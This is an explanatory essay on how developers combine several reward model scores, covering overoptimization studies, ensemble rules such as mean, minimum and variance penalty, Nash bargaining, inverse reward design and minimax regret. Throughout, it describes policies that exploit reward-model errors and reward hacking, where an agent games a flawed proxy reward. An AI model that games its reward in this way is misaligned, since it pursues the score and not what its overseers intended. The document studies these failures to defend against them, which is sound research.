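# How reward models and multiple objectives are combined in practice, and what this shows about bargaining between rival goals

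## Reward models, overoptimization and the rules for combining scores

Reinforcement learning scores an AI system's behaviour with a number, called the reward, and adjusts the system so that high-reward behaviour becomes more frequent. For language models, the reward often comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on preference judgements to score responses. The language model being trained is called the policy.

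Developers often use several reward models. They may train five on the same judgements because they don't trust any single one, or they may score helpfulness and safety separately because they want both. The training algorithm maximises a single number, so developers have to choose a function, called the aggregation rule, that combines the scores into one. The rule can be as simple as an average, but different rules can favour different responses given the same scores.

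The problem of combining rival goals is older than machine learning. Economists ask how two parties should divide a gain that neither can get alone, and moral philosophers ask how a person should act when they find several incompatible moral theories plausible. Some of their answers have the same mathematical form as the rules AI developers use to combine scores.

### Learning a score from comparisons

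The usual training data for a reward model are pairs. A rater sees a prompt *x* with two responses and marks the better one. To get from such marks to a score, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, set it out, the probability that a rater prefers response y₂ to response y₁ depends on the difference between their rewards:

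P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible under this formula.

The formula uses only differences in reward, so it doesn't fix the zero point, which can even change from one prompt to the next. The unit is also a convention. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) divides the difference in rewards by a noise scale, and doubling both the rewards and the noise scale leaves every probability unchanged. If the noise scale is 1, as in the formula above, one unit of reward is one unit of log-odds in a rater's choice. The unit then reflects how consistently raters choose, not how much the choice matters. A reward model for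 a quality on which raters nearly always agree will tend to spread its scores widely, even if the quality is trivial.

### What the policy does with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy produces *n* responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. No training takes place, but the effect is the same as using a different policy. The standard measure of how far this new policy is from the original is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of their new probability to their old one. For best-of-n it is about log n − (n − 1)/n, or roughly 6 units at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. Each further unit of divergence requires many more samples.

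Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward, a charge on the policy for moving away from the model it started as, so that training maximises

average reward − κ × KL(new policy, starting policy)

with κ setting the size of the charge. This problem has a known solution, which Aouad and colleagues use in their experiments under the name of exponential tilting: the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/κ) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Adding a constant to all rewards cancels out in the rescaling. Multiplying them does not. With κ = 1, a response that scores one point higher than another gains a factor of about 2.7 in relative probability, and if someone multiplies all the rewards by 10 the factor becomes about 22,000. Multiplying the rewards by 10 therefore has the same effect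 on the best policy as dividing κ by 10, which weakens the KL penalty.

### Overoptimization

The learned reward only approximates what people want, and strong optimisation pushes a policy towards responses where the approximation is bad. Overoptimization is the stage at which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. The classic measurement of it is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, in place of the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score during optimisation.

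The gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score with two curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast the policy improves at first, and β how fast exploitation reduces that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the gold score is back to its starting value. The researchers chose this form using runs with n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it at n up to 60,000. The KL penalty did not change the relation between distance and gold score. It only made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

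Overoptimization can occur without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

More comparison data helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The largest dataset has 500 times as many comparisons as the smallest, but the square root of the logarithm is only about 1.4 times as large. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fits the results almost as well (it explains 99.0% of the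 variation, against 99.2%), but the results rule out growth in proportion to the number of comparisons or its square root. In the simplified model that Aouad and colleagues analyse, the distance a policy can usefully move also grows only with the logarithm of the data, and moving further risks exploiting the reward model.

It is worth asking which errors do the damage. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then, as Gao and colleagues show, optimisation delivers a fixed share of the gain it appears to deliver, namely

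Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. Averaging five reward models with independent noise would cut the noise variance to a fifth and raise the real share to five sixths, which is the basic statistical argument for averaging. But this kind of noise can never make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues conclude from the observed fall that either the noise has a different distribution or the scores contain another kind of error. A developer who wants to prevent the fall, and not only narrow the gap between apparent and real gain, therefore has reason to consider rules that respond to a single low score or to disagreement among the models.

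### One target or several wants

Several reward scores can be related in two quite different ways, and a rule for combining them may make sense in only one of those cases.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, train an ensemble of five reward models on identical data with different random seeds. All five estimate the same quantity, so when they disagree about a response, at least one of them is wrong. Taking the lowest score avoids overestimating the true reward as long as at least one model does not overestimate it. The average can still be too high. If the true score is 2, and four models give 2 but the fifth gives 22, the average is 6, and the policy is rewarded for producing more responses like that one. However, if one model mistakenly scores a good response too low, the minimum is also too low, even if the other four are right.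 Coste and colleagues acknowledge that such a conservative rule can reduce performance.

Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trains a separate model for each of a dozen principles, including factuality, toxicity and conciseness. This is a multi-objective reward, which combines scores for different things that are all wanted. A long and thorough answer may score high on detail and low on conciseness, and both scores may be accurate, so the disagreement reflects a trade-off. Taking the minimum is still possible, but the reason for it is now the moral or practical one that no principle should fall too far behind. Williams notes that economists associate this rule with the philosopher John Rawls.

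The difference is clearest in the uncertainty-penalised rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. If a response scores 5, 5 and 5, and a revision raises the first score to 9 without changing the others, a penalty of 0.5 per unit of variance lowers the combined reward from 5 to about 4.56. In an ensemble that is defensible, because a jump in one model's score that the others do not share is a sign of exploitation. In a multi-objective reward it is perverse, because the response has become better in one respect and worse in none. Williams asks that a combining rule be monotone in each score, meaning that a rise in that score always moves the total in the same direction or leaves it unchanged. The variance penalty, which is on Williams's own list of rules, fails this test once a score is far enough above the mean.

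Goal ambiguity arises when several reward functions fit the evidence about what someone wanted but favor different actions. Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy up a folder of files. One reading of the request rewards freeing disk space, and another rewards saving the user time when looking for a document. This resembles the ensemble of reward models, because the readings are rival hypotheses about what the user meant. Each has some probability of being right, and there is no reason to satisfy one that is wrong.

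Ambiguous goals only partly resemble an ensemble, though. Members of an ensemble are near-copies of each other with roughly comparable scores, whereas megabytes and minutes share no unit and no obvious zero. The multi-objective case has the same problem, but goal ambiguity makes it worse because there may be no one to ask how many megabytes are worth a minute. Sometimes the user did want both things, and the ambiguity was really an unstated trade-off. A rule for combining scores under ambiguous goals has to handle both interpretations of the goal that may be mistaken and scores on different scales. Bargaining theory addresses the problem of scales, but it is much less clear whether it suits parties that may simply be mistaken.

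### Nash bargaining and the moral parliament

In a bargaining problem, two parties have more than one possible agreement that would leave both better off. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gave the classic solution. It measures each party's gain from the disagreement point, which is the outcome if they reach no agreement. Nash asked for a solution with four properties. No other available agreement should be better for both parties. Parties in symmetrical positions should fare equally well. Removing agreements that would not have been chosen should not change the result. Changing the zero or unit of either party's utility function should not change it either. The only rule that satisfies all four is to choose the agreement that maximises the Nash product, (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂), where u is a party's utility from the agreement and d is its utility at the disagreement point. Another solution,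 due to Ehud Kalai, maximises the smallest gain instead. It is the bargaining version of the minimum rule, but its result depends on the units used for each party's utility.

The moral parliament is a proposal for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Bostrom (2009) imagined that each theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to its probability, and that the person acts on the result of their bargaining and voting. He presented this as "a kind of metaphor" that leaves a good deal open. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, made it more definite by adding a voting procedure. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, instead used Nash's formula, raising each theory's gain to the power of the agent's credence in that theory. They had difficulty choosing the disagreement point,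 which is the outcome if bargaining fails. There is no fact about what happens when two moral theories fail to agree, whereas two companies that fail to agree go on as before. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, such as doing nothing, or the lowest value that each theory assigns to any available option, and find none of them clearly right. They tentatively prefer a weighted sum of the theories' values, on a common scale, to the Nash approach.

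### The rules applied to one example

In the formulas below, r₁ to rₖ are the scores that *k* reward models give one response, and m is their mean.

| Rule | Combined reward | What the user must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | m = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k | weights, if they are to differ |
| Median | the middle score | nothing |
| Minimum | the lowest score | nothing |
| Soft minimum | Σ wᵢrᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to e^(−rᵢ/T) and Σ wᵢ = 1 | the temperature T |
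| Mean minus variance | m − λ × (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − m)² | the penalty λ |
| Nash product | (r₁ − d₁) × … × (rₖ − dₖ) | the disagreement point d |
| Variance-normalised sum | Σ (rᵢ − μᵢ) / sᵢ | the set of options over which to compute model i's mean μᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ |

The soft minimum is an average that gives low scores more weight. It approaches the minimum as T approaches zero and the mean as T grows. For large T it is close to the mean minus 1/T times the variance, so it behaves much like the variance rule. Eisenstein and colleagues use a variant of the variance rule that subtracts the standard deviation instead. Williams takes the *k*-th root of the Nash product, which does not affect the ranking of responses, and sets every dᵢ to zero.

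Suppose three reward models give response A scores of 9, 8 and 1, response B scores of 5, 5 and 5, and response C scores of 7, 6 and 3. The first two models rank A first, the third ranks it last, and all three rank C second. In the table below, the disagreement point is zero, and the variance-normalised sum uses each model's mean and standard deviation over A, B and C. The last two columns show which response wins after multiplying all of the third model's scores by 10, or after adding 10 to them.

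| Rule | A | B | C | Winner | Third model × 10 | Third model + 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.00 | 5.00 | 5.33 | A | B | A |
| Median | 8.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 | A | A | A |
| Minimum | 1.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 | B | A | A |
| Soft minimum, T = 10 | 4.63 | 5.00 | 5.03 | C | A | A |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 4.73 | 5.00 | 5.04 | C | A | A |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | −0.33 | 5.00 | 3.89 | B | A | A |
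| Nash product | 72 | 125 | 126 | C | C | A |
| Variance-normalised sum | 1.34 | −1.07 | −0.27 | A | A | A |

On the original scores, each response wins under some reasonable rule. A wins when the penalty λ is below about 0.07, C wins when it is between 0.07 and 0.115, and B wins when it is higher. The scores don't determine where the developer should set λ.

Multiplying the third model's scores by 10 adds no information about the responses, just as switching from centimetres to millimetres adds none about a length. But it changes the winner under the mean, because the third model's differences now outweigh those of the other two. It also changes the winner under the minimum, because A's one bad score, a 1 from the third model, has become a 10 and is no longer its lowest. Scaling up a model's positive scores therefore gives that model more influence over the mean and less over the minimum.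 The Nash product still selects C, since every response's product has grown by the same factor of 10.

Adding 10 to the third model's scores doesn't change which response has the highest mean, because all three responses gain the same amount. The minimum rule switches to A, again because the third model's low score no longer determines the minimum. The Nash product also switches to A, because the third model's scores have risen by 10 while its disagreement point has stayed at 0. A's apparent gain over disagreement on that model therefore rises from 1 to 11. If the developer also moves the disagreement point to 10, the gains return to their original values and C wins again.

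Changing any one model's zero point doesn't affect the winner under the mean, but changing its scale can. The winner under the Nash product is unaffected by a change in any one model's scale, but is unaffected by a change of zero point only if the disagreement point moves too. Either change can alter the winner under the minimum, the soft minimum, the variance penalty or the median. The median selects A in all three columns, but dividing the first model's scores by 10, or subtracting 10 from them, makes B the winner. The variance penalty also depends on the unit that all the models share. Multiplying all nine scores by 10 changes its winner at λ = 0.1 from C to B, because the variance grows by a factor of 100 and the mean only by 10. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead avoids this. Only the variance-normalised sum is unaffected by both changes in each model separately.

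Training the members of an ensemble on the same objective pushes their scores towards a common unit, but the scores still need a common zero point before taking a minimum or a median. Scores for separate principles, or for rival readings of a goal, usually have no common unit, so a rule that compares the raw scores may be relying on arbitrary differences in scale.

The Nash product also requires every gain to be positive. Reward models routinely give negative scores, and a response with scores of −9, −8 and 1 has the same product as A. The choice of disagreement point affects how much the rule favours compromise. Lowering it far enough for every model makes the product rank responses almost exactly as the mean does. Adding 10 to all nine original scores while leaving the disagreement point at zero is enough to make A the winner.

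The result also depends on whether the rule is applied to expected scores or to the scores of each output. Nash's theory allows lotteries, and a fair coin toss between A and B gives expected scores of 7, 6.5 and 3, which is at least as good as C on every model. The product of those expected scores is 136.5, more than C's 126. But the training set-up that Williams describes combines the scores for each output first and averages afterwards. This gives the coin toss only 98.5, the midpoint between the two outputs' products of 72 and 125, so C stays ahead. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count the treatment of lotteries against the Nash approach. In one of their cases, a donor torn between poverty relief and animal welfare wants to split a budget between them, and the Nash solution can treat a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole budget as equally good. Most people drawn to splitting would not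 accept the coin toss as a substitute.

Variance normalisation looks like the cleanest solution to the scale problem. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends it as the method that most plausibly gives every person or theory "equal say". *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that it can rescale each utility function on its own, whereas the Nash solution sets the exchange rates between all of them jointly. But the rescaling depends on which options go into the calculation. Adding a fourth response D to the example, with scores of 0, 0 and 3, changes the winner from A to B. Every model scores D below B, so no sensible rule would choose it, but including it widens the spread of the first two models' scores and so reduces their influence. The sums become 0.81 for A, 1.42 for B and 0.95 for C.

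The Nash product has the same problem if the disagreement point is the lowest score available on each model. Without D, that point is (5, 5, 1) and C wins, but adding D moves it to (0, 0, 1) and B wins. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose fixing both rules by computing the spread, or the disagreement point, only from options that no other option beats on every count. This is easy with four listed responses, but a policy can produce any text, so a developer has to estimate the spread from a sample that changes as the policy does.

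## Inverse reward design and the worst-case reading of a stated goal

A designer who writes a reward function has particular situations in mind, and the function may reward the wrong behaviour in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats this as a problem of interpretation. In its running example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Alice never thought about lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that maximises the reward as written drives straight through any lava it meets.

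This is a simple case of goal ambiguity. Reward functions that penalise, ignore or favour lava all fit what Alice wrote and tested, but they lead to different routes.

### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat Alice's reward, which they call the proxy, as evidence about the true reward. They assume that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to behaviour with high true reward in the training environment, but assume nothing about how well the proxy works elsewhere.

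In their model a list of features φ describes each route, for instance by how much of each terrain it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights *w*, one per feature, and the reward for a route is the weighted sum w·φ. The robot first works out how it would behave in the training environment if it maximised the proxy, and records the average features of that behaviour, φ̃. It then asks how well the same behaviour would score under each candidate for the true reward. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate in light of the proxy:

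P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the candidate's prior probability, and β is the robot's estimate of how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Z(w) sums the exponential term over all the proxies the designer could have written. Without Z(w), a candidate that gave every route a high reward would be rated probable whatever proxy the designer had written.

The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero, as it would be for any other proxy, and the lava weight drops out of the formula. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's beliefs about lava don't change, even if Alice's reward explicitly gives lava a weight of zero. The weights on dirt and grass stay in the formula, because changing them could have changed the robot's route in training.

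Computing Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways, either by using a sample of proxies or by replacing the sum over proxies with a sum over routes. The second method amounts to inferring Alice's reward as if she had demonstrated the training behaviour β times.

### Planning for the worst sampled reward

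To choose the robot's route, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior and pick the route whose lowest reward across the sample is highest. Maximising expected reward would ignore the robot's uncertainty, because it is the same as maximising the reward with average weights. If the robot's beliefs about the lava weight centre on zero, the average is zero and the robot still drives through the lava.

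Under this rule, a reward function's probability affects only whether it gets into the sample. One with a posterior probability of 1% has about a 10% chance of appearing among 10 draws and a 63% chance among 100. Once it appears, it counts as much as any other, so a larger sample tends to make the robot more cautious.

The robot can take the minimum once for the whole route or separately at every step. Suppose a route crosses two squares, worth 3 and −1 under one reward function and −1 and 3 under another. The route earns 2 under either function, but the stepwise minimum gives it −2. The stepwise version can therefore reject a route that scores well under every candidate reward function. Yet in a preliminary comparison, the stepwise version was much better at avoiding trouble. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because the whole-route version needs a single sampled function that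 gives a low reward to every dangerous terrain, while the stepwise version can use a different sampled function for each.

### The lava experiments

The main experiments used grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers compared a robot that used inverse reward design with one that followed the proxy literally, and measured the share of test runs in which each entered a lava square.

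In two simple conditions, the robot had ready-made terrain features. In one, lava had its own feature but hadn't appeared in training. The other tested reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test one identified lava as grass and the other identified it as the target. Weights on either sensor would have produced the same training behaviour, so the posterior didn't determine which sensor mattered, and the cautious robot headed for squares that both sensors identified as the target.

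In two harder conditions, the robot received no ready-made features, only 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. In one condition, the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of the familiar terrains. In the other, a classifier labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, and the designer assigned rewards to the labels.

The robot using inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal robot in both simple conditions, and the results with raw observations were similar. Both robots did worse with the classifier. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target, and the inference had to use labels that depended non-linearly on the observations.

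These results support the inference more than the planning rule. A robot that never moved would have had a perfect score on the measure used. The only new terrain was harmful, so the experiments could not show what the robot loses by avoiding harmless or useful novelty. The method also needs a candidate reward function close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no linear reward function would come close.

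### Choosing a baseline

Worst-case planning also had the zero-point problem described earlier. Suppose the robot must choose between two actions, and an arbitrary shift of the features gives the second a reward of 0 under every reward function. The robot then picks the second action unless every sampled function prefers the first. An equally arbitrary shift could have made the first action the default.

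Hadfield-Menell and colleagues respond by measuring each reward function from a common reference point. Their rule then has the same form as Kalai's bargaining solution. The sampled reward functions correspond to the parties, the reference point is the disagreement point, and the robot maximises the smallest gain. If the reference point is an available plan, the robot will not choose a plan that scores worse than it under any of the sampled functions.

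They compare three reference points. If the initial state counts as zero, the robot tends to stay where it is when the reward functions disagree strongly. If the average features of its training behaviour count as zero, it tries to do what it would have done in training. The third option subtracts the logarithm of the sum of e^(reward) over all routes, which compares each route with the alternatives under the same reward function. The training baseline worked best, which they think was probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. For language models, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, similarly maximise the worst-case improvement over a reference policy.

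A small example shows how much depends on this choice. A delivery robot trained in an empty building now works in an occupied one. Its training fits two readings of its goal, one that rewards only speed and one that also rewards quiet. The robot must pick one of four plans. The last column gives each plan's largest regret across the two readings, where regret is how much less reward the plan earns than the best plan under the same reading.

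| Plan | Speed only | Speed and quiet | Smallest gain over staying put | Smallest gain over usual speed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Usual speed | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Moderate speed | 8 | 3 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Slow | 6 | 5 | 5 | −4 | 4 |

The slow plan wins when plans are compared with staying put, but the usual speed wins when it is itself the baseline, because each alternative is then worse under at least one reading of the goal. The baseline therefore determines whether acting at all or departing from habit counts as risky.

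The third reference point used by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues selects the moderate plan, as does minimising the largest regret. The two methods agree because this reference point, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, is a smoothed maximum. Subtracting it from a plan's reward therefore roughly compares the plan with the best one available.

### The price of caution

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava if it had never seen either. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) argues that the right amount of caution depends on the task. A self-driving car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner needs much less caution around an unfamiliar floor pattern.

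Their method maximises a mix of the expected reward and the average reward over the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of the posterior. The user sets the balance. Unlike the minimum over a sample, the method accounts for how probable the bad readings are. The average over the worst cases still depends on where each reward function places zero, and one version of the method measures the policy against the demonstrator's performance.

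### Minimising the largest regret

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply minimax regret to a set of possible reward functions. For each function, they compute how much a policy loses against the best policy for that function, and they choose the policy whose largest loss is smallest. If that loss is δ, no other policy could earn over δ more than the chosen one, whichever function is true. A reward function under which every policy does badly has little influence on this choice, though it can dominate a worst-case calculation.

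Regan and Boutilier tested the rule on 20 random decision problems with 50 unknown rewards each. The program started with upper and lower bounds on the rewards and could query whether a particular reward was at least some value. Using regret to select queries, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 queries on average. Its policies were also much closer to optimal than worst-case policies. Part of the advantage came from better queries. In a larger problem about allocating servers, the regret method's queries covered 12% of the rewards, while the worst-case method's covered 68%. The random problems drew their true rewards uniformly from a fixed interval, so they contained none of the rare disasters that make worst-case planning attractive.

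Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* that finding even one minimax-regret policy is NP-hard if the policy must be deterministic and have no memory. They also find that when the agent learns which model is correct shortly before acting, going from one prepared policy to two reduces regret the most, often to near zero. An agent that can ask one question before it starts may therefore need to compromise much less.

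Regret solves the zero-point problem, since adding a constant to a reward function raises the rewards of the chosen plan and the best plan equally. It doesn't solve the scale problem, because multiplying the rewards under the second reading in the delivery example by 10 makes the slow plan win. The result also depends on options that nobody chooses. Adding an overnight delivery worth 1 under the first reading and 11 under the second switches the choice from moderate to slow, which violates one of Nash's four conditions.

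Minimax regret has a more serious problem in the lava case. Suppose a detour is worth 5, and crossing an unfamiliar terrain is worth −10 if it is lava and 30 if it is gold. Worst-case planning takes the detour. Minimax regret crosses, because the detour could turn out 25 worse than crossing, while crossing could turn out only 15 worse than the detour. With these two routes available, minimax regret crosses whenever the terrain's possible rewards lie equally far above and below zero and the direct route is otherwise better, so a robot with such symmetric beliefs would cross even if the terrain were lava.

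The calculation treats a missed gain and an actual loss alike. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) generalize this objection in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*: distance from the best outcome cannot distinguish a suboptimal result from a harmful one. They propose measuring from what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. This baseline resembles the initial-state baseline, but it allows for changes that would happen without the agent. In their grid example, people keep improving things, and the no-agent baseline is worth about 7.8, compared with 4.1 for freezing the world as it stands, so an agent that froze the world would be doing harm by this measure.

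### Minimax regret and goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that only happened to coincide with the intended one in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a mouse that should find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese.

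They prove that if mazes that separate the two goals are rare enough, a policy can pursue the corner in every maze and still come within the training algorithm's margin of error. Minimax regret excludes such a policy because the policy's regret is large in the rare mazes. Any policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best possible performance on any mix of mazes.

In two of the three maze tasks tested, agents trained in the ordinary way on randomly drawn mazes learned the wrong goal until about 10% of the mazes distinguished between the goals. In the third, 1% was enough. The regret-based methods add an adversary, a program that keeps returning to mazes where the agent's estimated regret is high. With all of these methods, agents learned the right goal in the corner task when 1% of the mazes distinguished between the goals. The strongest version could also edit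 mazes and used the exact value of the highest achievable reward. Its agents learned the right goal in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

With estimated regret, the same editing method did worse than ordinary training on a task about collecting keys to open chests. The agent rarely achieved a high reward by chance in the mazes that mattered, so the program underestimated the highest reward possible there. Replacing regret with worst-case reward led the adversary to fill its collection with mazes where the agent earned nothing, and the agent didn't learn to perform well even in ordinary mazes. A maze with unreachable cheese has the lowest possible reward but zero regret, since no policy could do better.

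This is good evidence that regret is useful for finding situations where two goals favor different actions, but not yet that it is useful for choosing between rival goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues vary the maze and assume a reliable reward in every one, whereas Alice's robot gets no signal that lava is bad. Their agent can see which maze it is in, so one policy can be optimal in all of them. A robot that cannot tell which reward function is true may have no such policy, and minimax regret then only limits its loss. In the choice between the detour and the unfamiliar terrain, that limit was 15.

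## Mean, minimum and variance penalty tested against a simulated true reward

In 2023, Coste and colleagues applied worst-case rules to language models in what they describe as the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization in models trained on preferences. They compared the mean of the reward models' scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Unlike Alice's robot, which had no evidence about lava, their five reward models learned from the same judgements and still scored some responses differently.

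### Why optimisation selects overestimates

A reward model can be accurate on average and still be a bad target for optimisation. Suppose ordinary responses have true scores between 0 and 3, and all five models score them correctly. One response in 1,000 is worthless, with a true score of 0, but one model gives it 10. If a developer uses that model alone to score 10 samples and keeps the one it scores highest, there is about a 1% chance of ending up with a worthless response. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 samples and nearly 100% with 12,500, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

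The worthless response's five scores are 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 2, so a large sample will usually contain an ordinary response that beats it. But a faulty score of 20 instead of 10 would raise the mean to 4, and the worthless response would win again. The minimum is 0 in both cases. The variance of the original scores is 16, so with λ = 0.5 the score after the variance penalty is 2 − 8 = −6.

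Underestimates usually do much less harm than overestimates. If one model scores a good response at −10, the minimum rule discards it, but a sample of 1,000 probably contains others nearly as good. Suppose each of the five models independently overestimates 10% of responses and underestimates another 10%. The minimum is too high only when all five overestimate, which happens for one response in 100,000, but it is too low whenever any model underestimates, which happens for 41% of responses. The rule therefore adds many less harmful errors but removes nearly all the more harmful ones, and this trade-off improves as optimisation gets stronger.

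The argument holds only if the models' errors are largely independent and good alternatives are plentiful. If one model undervalues every answer that admits uncertainty, the minimum rule discourages all such answers, and more sampling won't correct this. The delivery robot had only four plans, so wrongly rejecting one could leave it with a much worse one.

### The experiment

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues but used openly available models instead of closed ones. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold reward model had 7 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters on those labels. In one version they left the labels unchanged, and in another they reversed 25% of them, because human raters often disagree at least that much.

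The five members of an ensemble differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. Best-of-n used up to 12,500 samples per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes small changes to the policy, ran for 3,000 steps.

The baseline was the average result of optimising against each of the five models alone. This is a reasonable comparison because a developer can't easily tell in advance which model is robust. The model with the highest error on held-out comparisons did not overoptimise, while others with lower errors did.

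### Gains from averaging and gains from caution

With 44-million-parameter reward models and correct labels, all three rules raised the final gold score in best-of-n by about 30%. With 25% of labels wrong, the gain was up to about 75% (the abstract gives 70%). When labels were wrong, overoptimization occurred under the mean but not under the minimum or the variance penalty. The runs with correct labels are a weaker test, because the researchers found overoptimization hard to produce with the number of samples they could generate.

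Percentage gains in a gold score are hard to interpret, because a reward model's zero is arbitrary. A rise from 1 to 1.75 is a gain of 75%, but adding 1 to every gold score would turn the same improvement into a gain of 37.5%. Coste and colleagues also report win rates, the share of comparisons in which the gold model preferred a rule's response to one chosen with a single reward model. Those do not depend on the zero or the unit. In the best-of-n runs with wrong labels, the mean won 57.8% of comparisons, the minimum 58.3% and the variance penalty 58.2%. The differences between rules were larger for some other model sizes, also with 25% wrong labels:

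| Reward model size | Optimisation | Mean | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, most of the improvement comes from using five models instead of one, and caution adds little. In PPO, the variance penalty beats the mean by 7 or 8 points, although win rates across the five single models have a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points. With the smallest reward models, the minimum won 57.9% in PPO, close to the variance penalty's win rate. Caution helping more in PPO is roughly what we would expect from the argument for it, if PPO exploits errors more thoroughly than best-of-n does.

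Without a KL penalty, PPO overoptimized even the conservative rules. A penalty of 0.01 prevented this with no notable loss of gold score, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. With the 0.01 penalty, the ensembles also remained stable when the researchers extended training to 10,000 steps.

For the main PPO comparison, the researchers gave each rule the KL penalty that led to the highest final gold score. Developers cannot choose the penalty this way in practice because they cannot measure the true reward, and if they could, they would have less need for an ensemble.

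### How disagreement grows

Coste and colleagues tracked the variance among the five scores during PPO. When the policy maximised the mean, the variance started low and almost tripled with correct labels. When some labels were wrong, it started much higher and grew to about 2.5 times its initial value. The variance penalty limited this growth to about 20%, even with a small λ of 0.1.

Variance predictably grew little under the variance penalty, which penalises it directly. Its growth under the mean is better evidence because the mean doesn't reward disagreement between models. The policy must have moved towards responses that some models score much higher than others do, which fits the explanation that it was exploiting individual models' overestimates.

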